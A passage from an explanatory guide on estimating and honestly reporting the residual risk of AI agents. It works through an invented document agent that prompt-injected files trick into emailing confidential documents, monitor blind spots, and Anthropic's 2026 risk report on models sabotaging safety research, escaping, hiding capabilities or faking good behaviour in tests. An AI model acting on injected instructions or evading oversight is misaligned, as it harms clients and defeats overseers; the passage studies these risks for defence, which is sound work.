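The calculation assumes that the monitor flags 80% of the emails that get past the domain block, but the test may not have measured that. The security team might have made the monitor less sensitive to emails for established clients to reduce false alarms. For example, the monitor might have flagged 76 of the 90 planted emails sent to a new test domain that the firm had added to the approved list, but only four of the ten sent to a test account at an established client.

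That is 80% overall. But real attacks that get past the block go mostly to established clients, since they make up most of the approved list. The block and the monitor therefore share a blind spot, and the relevant detection rate is closer to 40%:

leaks = 400 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.75) = 14

Fourteen leaks is over the limit of ten, although neither control has changed since the test. Twelve of the 14 raise no alarm. If the weekly comparison still finds three-quarters of those, three leaks remain undiscovered instead of one. Ten planted emails are also too few to establish the 40% detection rate. The result is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 12%, which would mean about 18 leaks, to about 74%, which would mean about 9.

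If the assessor knows only the average rates, the range is even wider. A monitor that catches 80% of all attacks might catch all 20 of the emails that get through, or none of them. If staff stop three-quarters of the flagged emails, the firm would have anywhere from 5 to 20 leaks.

In *AI Sandboxes*, a framework for judging tests of AI systems in contained environments, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) warn that controls can fail together if they depend on the same sensor, clock or chain of authority. For example, a robot's software stop command is not an independent safeguard if it has to wait in the same blocked queue as the robot's other commands. They argue this in principle and do not measure how often real controls share such dependencies.

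An assessor can look for overlap by asking, for each pair of controls in a row, what single fault would defeat both. At the firm, this fault might be a wrong entry in the client list, or an administrator who can change both the block and the monitor. The assessor should then test the second control on attacks that have already beaten the first. The assessor could start with the ten files that got through in the firm's test, but would need to write many more like them.

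### Three published formats

Guda and colleagues map six threats to their credit-application agents. For each threat, they name the strongest guarantee their controls provide and, in a separate column, the "residual not claimed closed". In simpler words, their map is:

| Threat | Guarantee | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Detect, under conditions | An injected value can still lead to a decision that is consistent with policy |
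| Misuse of identity or authority | Prevent | The identity system may give an agent the wrong role |
| Actions that nobody can audit | Prevent | The records omit anything the log has no field for |
| Tool abuse | Prevent | The agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use |
| Data leaving the permitted region | Prevent | The guarantee covers only data sent to the model, and other components may be in the wrong place |
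| Requests that escape policy checks | Prevent | The guarantee fails if a tool call bypasses the checks |

"Prevent" means that the threat cannot succeed in a case that meets all the system's rules. "Detect" means that a specified audit check will reveal a certain class of attacks. A weaker label, "mitigate", is for controls that only reduce the risk, but none of the six rows uses it.

The prompt injection row is an example of a precise entry. The system extracts a few fields from an applicant's documents and removes personal data, so the model never sees the originals. An attacker can still plant a value in one of those fields. Guda and colleagues propose an audit check that compares the factors behind each decision with the factors that the lender's policy calls for. The check would flag an injected value that made a decision depart from the policy, but not a false value that led to an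 approval the policy allowed.

It is easy to read the five "prevent" labels as stronger than they are, because their conditions are in another column. The identity guarantee, for example, depends on the identity system giving each agent the right role. That condition had already failed once in the real deployment, where agents at first ran on accounts with far more permissions than their tasks needed, and access reviews found grants that no role justified. The map also has no columns for test results, owners or review dates.

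Another of the deployment's problems does not appear in the map. The lender required applicants to have both a working phone number and a working email address, and about one in nine legitimate applicants had only one of them. The automated process could not serve these applicants, however creditworthy they were. The map has no row for this problem because it is organised by attack and no attacker was involved. An assessor should add rows for harm that the controls cause. At the invented firm, one such harm would be missing a tender deadline because the block refused a new client's address.

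Singh and colleagues use a table with columns for the threat, the controls, the evidence and the residual risk. The controls column separates prevention from detection and response. In the row on leaked passwords and keys, prevention includes short-lived access tokens, while detection and response include scanning for exposed secrets and replacing them. The evidence includes the scan report and a record of the replacement. The residual risk is that an agent with legitimate access may still reveal a secret in its output. The evidence column lists the records a reviewer should ask for, so a firm that copied it without adding results would still have no findings.

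Unusually, the map also covers failures of the assessment itself. One row covers people who tamper with evidence or report it selectively. The controls include hash-linked records and an independent rerun of the test, but an honest reviewer may still interpret intact records with bias.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US research organisation MITRE, covers more threats in less depth. Each row of its table describes a threat, lists relevant controls from NIST's catalogue, describes the residual risk in a few sentences, and links to ATLAS, MITRE's collection of known attacks on AI systems. The guide sorts the controls by whether they protect the operating environment, the AI platform, the model or the data. This makes it easy to notice when a firm has protected its model but not its training data.

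The residual risks in the guide are general warnings. For data poisoning (corrupting the data an AI system learns from), Kressel and colleagues warn that the data a firm uses as its standard of truth may be incomplete or unrepresentative, which would make checks against it ineffective. That could be true of any organisation, whether or not its controls work, so an assessor can use it as a question but not as a finding. The rows are more informative when read together. Several include the warning that access controls do not deal with insiders, so a firm that relies on access controls in all of those rows has the same gap in each.

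### A score for each failure path

Karim and colleagues offer a way to put a number on each row. They trace the path by which a failure spreads through a system and calculate

risk = F × R × E × S × A ÷ K

F is how often the threat arises, R is how easily it can reach the weak point, and E is how easy that point is to exploit. S is how severe the final outcome is, A is how much the harm grows as the failure spreads, and K is the strength of the controls, calculated as the probability of catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them.

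For the document agent, a hostile file has a 5% chance of causing a leak without the monitor and the engineer. With them, the chance is 2% (8 leaks from 400 files), so K is 5% / 2% = 2.5. If the block and the monitor share the blind spot described above, the chance rises to 3.5% and K falls to about 1.4.

Karim and colleagues allow an assessor to estimate K by multiplying a factor for each control when the controls act separately, but they warn against this when controls overlap or depend on each other. The document agent's monitor and engineer depend on each other. A monitor whose alarms nobody acts on prevents no leaks, and neither does an engineer who never receives an alarm, so each has a factor of 1. Multiplying these factors gives a K of 1, although the two controls together have a K of 2.5. When controls overlap, multiplying overestimates K. Two filters that stop the same half of all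 attacks have a combined K of 2, but multiplying their factors gives 4.

Karim and colleagues also simulate a bank's agent that processes loan documents. It scores 966,412, while the warehouse robot scores 2,563,283, or 2.65 times as much. Almost all of this difference comes from two settings, severity and amplification. They set these at 1.8 million and 1.65 for the robot, and at 0.9 million and 1.25 for the bank's agent, so the product of the two is 2.64 times as high for the robot. The remaining terms, including the strength of the controls, nearly cancel out. All the inputs are illustrative defaults, and Karim and colleagues leave calibration with real data to future work.

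The framework also adds a penalty for time a system spends in a degraded state without anyone being able to observe it. This time is worth tracking, and resembles the document agent's unknown leak. But both simulations cover only 0.75 seconds, so the penalty adds less than one point to a score of nearly a million. Karim and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the penalty dominates in simulations of a 12-hour hospital shift. An assessor would do better to report "one leak unknown" separately than to choose a weight for adding it to the other seven.

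The method is more useful for comparing improvements. Karim and colleagues weakened one control at a time and found that the robot's score rose most when they weakened response or detection, while the bank agent's rose most with weaker detection. The same exercise for the document agent gives these results:

| Change | Leaks a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 8 |
| The monitor flags every harmful email | 5 |
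| Staff stop every flagged email | 4 |
| Half as many files get past prevention | 4 |

Halving the number of files that get through would achieve as much as a perfect response, and may be easier. This comparison doesn't depend on the estimate of 400 hostile files, since a different number would change all four results in proportion.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people with little expertise cause large-scale harm. The paper estimates how much harm the assistant would add, based on how long testers need to get past its safeguards.

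First, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Testers then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has got answered after each hour. The developer does not ban testers, but adds the time they would have lost to a ban, as measured in a separate test. The resulting curve shows how much effort it takes to get a given number of answers.

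The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) gives the share of those people who would keep trying for time t, and p(t) is their chance of success after that time. The integral adds up the product of f(t) and p(t) over all lengths of time.

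Safeguards affect p(t) by making everything take longer. If a person needs r answers, can get Q answers a day from an unprotected assistant, and loses E(r) days to the safeguards, then

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

A person with the protected assistant therefore reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later. The harm due to the assistant is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm if no such assistant existed. (The paper's printed formula for the second quantity uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant, which appears to be a slip, since the definitions call for the curve with no assistant.)

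In an invented example, ten people a year make an attempt, and anyone who works for ten weeks with an unprotected assistant has a 20% chance of success. Half of the ten would work that long, so one succeeds each year on average (10 × 0.5 × 0.2). In tests, safeguards add 30 weeks. Only 5% of people would persist for the full 40 weeks, so expected successes fall to 0.1 a year (10 × 0.05 × 0.2). If 0.02 a year would have succeeded without any assistant, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.08 a year.

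The result depends heavily on how long people persist, which the developer can't measure by testing the assistant. If 10% of people, rather than 5%, would work for 40 weeks, the assistant adds 0.18 successes a year, more than twice as many. Experts also estimate the number of attempts and the damage, so measuring the testers' time carefully does not make the final figure precise. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk.

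Clymer and colleagues' safety case continues after release. Testers keep looking for weaknesses, and the developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, if necessary by restricting access. In one simulation, somebody discovers a method that defeats all the safeguards, and the estimated risk takes three months to reach the developer's limit, so a response within a month would be fast enough. A one-month deadline works only for harm that takes an attacker weeks or months to prepare, and they leave faster threats as an open question.

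The document agent faces one of those faster threats, since a leak takes one file and ten minutes, but measuring an attacker's effort is still useful. With a 2% chance of a leak per file, an outsider needs about 50 files on average to obtain a document. At ten minutes per file, that is about eight hours of work. Few people would do that for an old price list, but a rival might for the terms of a merger. Over those 50 files, the monitor would flag two emails on average, giving the firm a chance to block the sender.

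A safety case also shows which assumptions need a review date. One claim in the example is that the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. This rested partly on a 2025 judgement that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. AISI found that newer models recognise tests more often, so a developer reusing the argument today would have to re-examine the claim.

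### Numbers, scales and plain descriptions

A number suits the document agent's first row because the firm has test counts and the head of operations has set a limit in the same unit. For pasted text, any number would be a guess. Writing that nobody has tested the monitor on pasted text, and that the firm might never discover such a leak, is more useful because it shows readers what to test next. A rating of "medium" would not.

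An ordered scale is appropriate when the assessor has reasons to think one risk is greater than another but has no reliable counts. The assessor should give those reasons next to the rating. Khoo and colleagues do this for a hypothetical agent that builds web apps for people who can't program. They rate the likelihood that it deletes database files at 4 out of 5, because similar tools have done so, although rarely. They rate the impact at 3, because the apps are not yet in live use. A reader who knows of more incidents, or plans to put the apps into live use, can see which rating to change.

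Those ratings describe the risk before the company adds the recommended controls. To rate residual risk, an assessor has to rate the risks again after the controls are added. Installing a filter isn't enough to lower a rating from 5 to 3, because filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones, as Khoo and colleagues note. The map should also keep risks that fall below the organisation's cut-off. The company with the web-app agent deals with risks rated 3 or more for likelihood, while the one with the research agent deals only with those rated 4 or more. A risk rated 3 would be left off the second company's list even if both faced the same danger.

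Adding up the rows can also mislead. The document agent's total comes to eight leaks a year only if the two unknown rows are counted as zero. The firm can report eight for the first row and list the other two beside it as unknown, but a claim about the whole agent can be no stronger than the claim for the row with the weakest evidence.

Even within the first row, the figure of eight treats all documents alike. If one in 40 confidential documents concerned a merger, eight leaks a year would suggest one merger leak every five years. But attackers choose what to ask for, so the true rate could be much higher. Merger papers should therefore have their own row, with a note that one successful file could permanently disclose the terms. Even without a better estimate, the firm can move these papers to a store that the agent cannot search, though staff who work on mergers will then have to look them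 up themselves.

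## Reporting residual risk without overclaiming

The head of operations may read the whole residual-risk map, but a client will probably see one sentence based on it, perhaps on the firm's website. Overclaiming means claiming more safety or security than the tests, records and assumptions support. It often happens when somebody shortens a careful finding. For example, "about eight leaks a year, with two other risks unmeasured" becomes "low risk" in a slide and "secure" in a brochure, although nobody meant to mislead.

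### The parts of a defensible statement

A statement about residual risk needs eight parts if readers are to check it. For the first row of the document agent's map, they might be:

| Part | Entry for the document agent | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The agent with the model, approved list and monitor settings in use on 1 December 2026 | Applying the result to a later model |
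| Threat and attacker | An outsider who sends hostile files and has no account at the firm | Assuming that it covers dishonest staff or stolen passwords |
| Period | The next 12 months, with a review by 1 March 2027 | Relying on an old result |
| Evidence | 10 of 200 test files got past prevention, the monitor flagged 80 of 100 planted emails, and staff stopped 15 of 20 flagged emails | Taking an opinion for a measurement |
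| Confidence | About 8 leaks a year, or 4 to 14 allowing for chance in the first test alone | Treating 8 as exact |
| Assumptions | Outsiders send 400 hostile files a year, and real attacks resemble the tests | Overlooking what could make the estimate wrong |
| Not covered | Confidential text pasted into emails, and false summaries | Taking one row for the whole agent |
| What would void it | A model update, a new tool, or five confirmed leaks before the review | Defending the estimate after events have contradicted it |

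The number in the last row is based on the estimate. The firm expects to learn of about seven of the eight leaks a year, or slightly under two every three months. If the estimate is right, the chance of learning of five or more in three months is only about 3%. Choosing the number in advance makes it harder to explain the leaks away later.

Singh and colleagues recommend similar wording and separate what testers observed, such as 10 of 200 files getting through, from the conclusion about real use, here eight leaks a year. Firms often conflate the two, but the conclusion follows only if the assumptions hold. The paper sorts those assumptions under six headings: how closely the test setup matches the real one, which events the testers tried, what the monitors could not detect, what limited the harm during the test, why the results should carry over to real use, and who may review the evidence.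 Writing the assumptions down lets a critic say which one is false.

### Four overclaims rewritten

The firm's sales staff might describe the document agent in any of these ways:

| Overclaim | Rewrite | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| "Secure against injection" | In tests of the current version, 10 of 200 hostile files got past the model's training and the domain block. With the monitor and the ten-minute hold, we expect about 8 leaks a year. | The promise that it won't happen. Clients now know that the firm expects leaks. |
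| "Fully monitored" | The monitor scans the attachments of every outgoing email. It flagged 80 of 100 planted leaks. Nobody has tested it on pasted text. | The suggestion that the monitor catches whatever it scans. |
| "Tamper-proof logs" | The agent cannot alter its log, but our administrators could. Each week we look for emails missing from the log. We do not check for missing records of opened files. | The use of the log as proof against the firm itself. |
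| "Tested safe" | We tested whether hostile files could make the agent email whole documents to outsiders, and some did. We have not tested other kinds of harm. | Any verdict on the agent as a whole. |

"Tested safe" would have been an overclaim even if none of the 200 files had succeeded, because a clean result from 200 tests is compatible with a true success rate of about 1.5%. The firm could easily recover part of its claim about the logs by lodging checkpoints with an outsider. It could then truthfully say that nobody can rewrite older entries without leaving a mismatch.

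These rewrites can lose a firm business, because a client comparing two suppliers may prefer the one that still says "secure", even if its agent leaks more. The firm can reduce this risk by telling clients which figures to ask the rival for. A shared rule would help more, because it would bind the rival too. Kang and colleagues propose one for security agents that only give advice. It would bar vendors from marketing them as having "full autonomy" or "zero false positives", or as "AI security" without qualification, and would require vendors to disclose how much autonomy the product has and the conditions in which it may operate.

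### Stating what a control does not do

Readers often credit a control with more than its designers intended. *Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in its definitions. Its system checks whether a payment meets rules on matters such as sanctions and money laundering, then issues a signed, time-limited decision. According to the definitions, a favourable decision does not establish that anyone has authority to make the payment, that there is capacity for it, or that it may go ahead. A separate record registers each AI agent and establishes "what the workload is, not what it may do".

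The writers are executives at ChainIT, the company behind the system, so they had a commercial reason to claim more. Their exclusions are useful because each one identifies a specific wrong inference. It also helps that a check can return "Stale/Unknown", so expired evidence does not count as a pass.

Claims about the document agent's controls need similar exclusions. The domain block checks only that a recipient's domain is on the list, so a document can still go to someone who should not have it. A log entry that matches a gateway delivery shows that an email left, but not that anyone at the firm wanted it sent. The head of operations' signature records who accepted the risk and is not evidence of how large the risk is.

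### The weakest-link rule

Most claims about safety in real use depend on several kinds of evidence at once. Singh and colleagues grade each kind as Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent, and cap the claim at the lowest grade among those it needs:

L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D)

D is the claim about real use. Rel(D) is the set of kinds of evidence whose failure would by itself defeat the argument for D, and e(d) is the grade of each kind d in that set. Public evidence too thin to grade counts as Absent here.

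One of their worked examples is an agent that uses software tools. Developers test it in WebArena, which provides self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox, which provides tools that remember earlier actions. The agent completes most of its tasks, and somebody concludes that it can safely operate real accounts. The evidence for that conclusion might look like this:

| Evidence needed | Grade | Reason |
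|---|---|---|
| Observation of what the agent did | Strong | The testers kept complete records |
| Ability to repeat the test | Strong | The tasks have fixed versions |
| Resistance to attack | Weak | The tests left out hidden instructions |
| Consequences in real use | Weak | The tests left out actions that nobody can undo |
| Limits on the agent's power over real accounts | Absent | Nobody tested the permission checks |

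The cap is Absent, so the tests do not support the claim at all. They do support the narrower claim that the agent completed these tasks with the tools it had in the test. Doubling the number of tasks would not raise the cap, because it would improve only evidence that is already strong.

The firm can apply the same reasoning to its estimate of eight leaks a year. Its test records are good, but it has only assumed that real attacks resemble the test files and only estimated that 400 hostile files arrive each year. Both inputs are weak, so the leak estimate is weak too. Testing another 2,000 files of the same kind would narrow the range of 4 to 14 leaks but wouldn't change the grade. To raise the grade, the firm would have to improve both inputs, perhaps by collecting the hostile files it receives and basing new tests on them.

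### Whether the rule is too strict

Nearly everything gets a low grade under this rule. Singh and colleagues compared families of test environments for robots, vehicles and industrial systems, and none was rated Strong for realistic sensing, the physical response of machinery, or evidence that simulated results carry over to reality. A claim that depends on any of these can therefore be rated Moderate at best. A manager choosing between two systems learns little from the grades if both are Weak.

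Probability theory still supports the cap. If a claim depends on five assumptions, the chance that all five are true cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, and it can be much lower. Five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to be true have only a 59% chance of all being true. The rule is too lenient in that respect, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a full set of Strong grades does not prove that the evidence is sufficient.

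The rule becomes too strict when an assessor treats alternative pieces of evidence as if each were necessary. The firm can use either its log or the mail gateway to establish that an email was sent, so a gap in the log need not weaken that finding. A separate safeguard can also make some evidence unnecessary. The claim that the mail tool refuses unlisted domains does not depend on realistic test files, because the assessor called the tool directly. Singh and colleagues allow this only if the safeguard is independent of the part it replaces.

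A firm could therefore raise its grade by leaving an embarrassing item off the list of what its claim needs. Singh and colleagues forbid this, but a firm could still do it, so the assessor should write the list before grading anything. The assessor should also show the full set of grades beside the cap, as they recommend. A Weak grade limits what the firm may claim, but the board may still reasonably run the agent if the worst likely loss is small.

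### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is a rare public attempt to argue for an overall level of residual risk. The 186-page report covers three threats. Its most developed argument concerns misalignment, which roughly means processing inside a model that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to the developer's stated principles. Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased internal model, as of 15 July.

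Anthropic divides the misalignment that could arise naturally in training into three kinds. For each, the risk is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does, multiplied by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The blogger thezvi sets out the claims, which use words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
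|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain contexts | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Three more claims support these. Anthropic considers the models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being noticed. It considers its list of eight routes sufficient. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low.

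Anthropic concludes from these claims that the risk from the routes it covers is very low, but it reports the risk as "low" because its uncertainty has increased. It reported "very low" in February. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change.

The numbered claims help a critic see which of them a new fact would undermine. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the one about covert capabilities were false, so that is the natural one to examine first. The evidence for it is that the models do badly in tests of hiding their actions and of reasoning without writing it down. thezvi objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide those capabilities, although some evidence from inside the models is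 partly reassuring. thezvi also doubts that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, since Anthropic at first overlooked the incidents in its own cybersecurity tests.

Readers can also attach different probabilities to the graded words without misreading the report. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would work 70% of the time. The chance of severe misalignment that safeguards fail to contain is then 0.3% (0.01 × 0.3). Another reader might take the same words to mean 5% and 55%, which gives 2.25% (0.05 × 0.45), or 7.5 times as much. thezvi knows of no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", and would lean towards "medium".

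thezvi also notices an inconsistency. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported an overall rating of "very low", yet it rated engineered misalignment alone as "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

Anthropic openly acknowledges many limitations, including that it may be wrong about covert capabilities and that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Uncertainty did move the overall rating by one step, so thezvi is not entirely fair in complaining that Anthropic repeatedly concedes such points in the report without changing its conclusions. But a reader cannot tell which limitation moved the rating, or how much worse things would have to look before it became "medium".

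The list of routes may also be incomplete. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model with largely benign motives can develop dangerous ones while people are using it, and that these can become widespread. It says that Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Mythos covers this risk reasonably well, but that other reports do not cover it adequately.

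In the part of its August report on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also corrected its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low". That part disclosed that classifiers had not run on contractors' chats, and The Next Web considers it the most serious in the document. An assessor should likewise correct an old statement that turns out to be wrong, since people may still be relying on it.

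### Cotra's criticism

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra thinks that checking these claims is premature. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

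Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence. Competitors could then copy methods that work. Independent scientists, who gain less than company staff from moving quickly, could form their own views. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra thinks METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came close to this standard. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code.

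The August report supports part of this criticism. Nobody can directly observe that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", but some of the facts the claim is based on can be checked, including the share of internal activity that Anthropic monitors and the share of planted misbehaviour that its monitors flag. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

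Outside reviewers can sometimes see evidence that the public cannot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one part of Anthropic's February report. It draws partly on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and five passages missing from the public version of the report. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on such evidence, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

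The firm should publish its test counts together with an estimate of how many leaks it expects from its document agent. Without the estimate, it could call any later number of leaks consistent with the data, even if it had published every test.

### Caveats that nobody can act on

A writer who fears overclaiming can hedge too much. Caveats such as "no system is perfectly secure" and "results may not generalise" are true of every system, so they cannot help anyone decide about the system being assessed. They mostly protect the writer, who can point to them after any failure.

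A usable caveat gives a condition, how much it would raise or lower the result, and a reason for someone to act. Instead of "the number of attacks is uncertain", assessors could write "if outsiders send 800 hostile files a year instead of 400, we expect 16 leaks, which is over the limit, so the security team will count hostile files each month". Similarly, they could replace "the tests may be unrepresentative" with "if the monitor catches only 40% of leaks to established clients, we expect about 14 leaks a year, so we will test those addresses next".

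Reassurances can be just as vague. Anthropic wrote that it believed it should be possible to mitigate the risk of models planting hidden flaws in code to help their successors, and that it would invest the necessary resources "if required". thezvi asks what would make this required and wants a commitment to act under stated conditions. A promise by the firm to "improve monitoring if needed" would be vague in the same way. Clients would know what to expect if the firm promised to stop the agent from sending attachments should it confirm five leaks before March.

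When nobody knows the size of an effect, the caveat cannot be this precise, and the assessor should say so and name the test that would reduce the uncertainty. The assessor should put a caveat beside the result if the effect could push the agent over its limit, but can put it in an appendix if the effect could change the estimate by only one leak.

### What to withhold, and how to say so

Precise caveats can help attackers. An outsider who reads the rewritten claim about monitoring learns to have the agent paste confidential text into an email instead of attaching the file. The firm also has the wording of the ten test files that worked, the list of approved domains and the monitor's settings, all of which would save an attacker time.

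Before withholding a detail, the assessor should weigh how much it would help an attacker against how much readers need it. The ten files are an easy case, because readers need to know how many worked but don't need the wording. The untested route, pasting text, is harder because clients need to know about it, and secrecy may not delay an attack for long when an attacker might think of it without help. The firm could reasonably leave the details out of its public version until the review on 15 January, while telling its board and affected clients in confidence. It should not let the public believe that the estimate covers every route.

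Anthropic says it redacts its risk reports mainly to meet legal duties and to protect intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly, but warns that many explanations will be very general. One entry in the contents list of its February report reads only "[Appendix redacted]", with no subject or reason. Anthropic gave more detail in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, explaining that it had removed text that might assist misuse or reveal commercial secrets, and that an internal Stress-Testing Team had seen that text. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the Stress-Testing Team and METR both saw the redacted text, and Anthropic asked them whether the redactions were appropriate.

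A good notice also says whether the missing material affects the conclusion. The firm's could read:

> We have left out one untested route and the text of ten test files, because attackers could use them. Our board and the assessor have seen both. The estimate of eight leaks a year excludes the untested route, which could raise the total. We will update this notice by 15 January 2027.

Withholding information from a risk report goes too far when nobody outside the company can judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Its policy guarantees a full outside review of such a report only if the report also covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a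 body that helps oversee the company, decide whether a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text, so some of them could object. Reviewers must also say whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the company, so the public can learn that a redaction matters without seeing the redacted text.

### What each reader needs

The same findings have to serve people who face different decisions:

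| Reader | Decision | What the firm should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Whether to run the agent, and what to spend on it | The estimate against the limit of ten, the range, merger papers separately, the cost and effect of each improvement, and everything withheld from others |
| Regulator | Whether the firm has met its duties | Test records, versions, a full list of incidents, and the name of whoever accepted the risk |
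| Client | Whether to let the agent handle its papers | The risk to its own papers, the untested routes, how soon the firm would report a leak, and how to opt out |
| Public | Whether to trust the firm and the rules it works under | The overall result, the main exclusions, who checked it, and a notice of what the firm withheld |

A board needs to see the objections to a risk report as well as its conclusion. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with the internal feedback. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway.

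Officials tend to ask about the limits of a search for incidents. After Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents. Anthropic's first scan had missed one. A firm that states the scope of its search from the start tells officials what it covered and avoids implying that there were no other incidents.

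An average over all clients is of limited use to any one of them. If a client's papers made up a tenth of the confidential documents, a total of eight leaks a year would give an estimate of 0.8 for that client. But a client in the middle of a takeover should assume a higher risk.

The public will mostly see what makes the headlines. The Next Web notes that most coverage of Anthropic's August report led with the change from "very low" to "low" and gave less prominence to the classifiers that had been off for eleven months. The firm cannot control what others quote, but it can put the main exclusion in the same sentence as the result: "We expect about eight leaks a year by email attachment, and that figure leaves out one route we have not tested."
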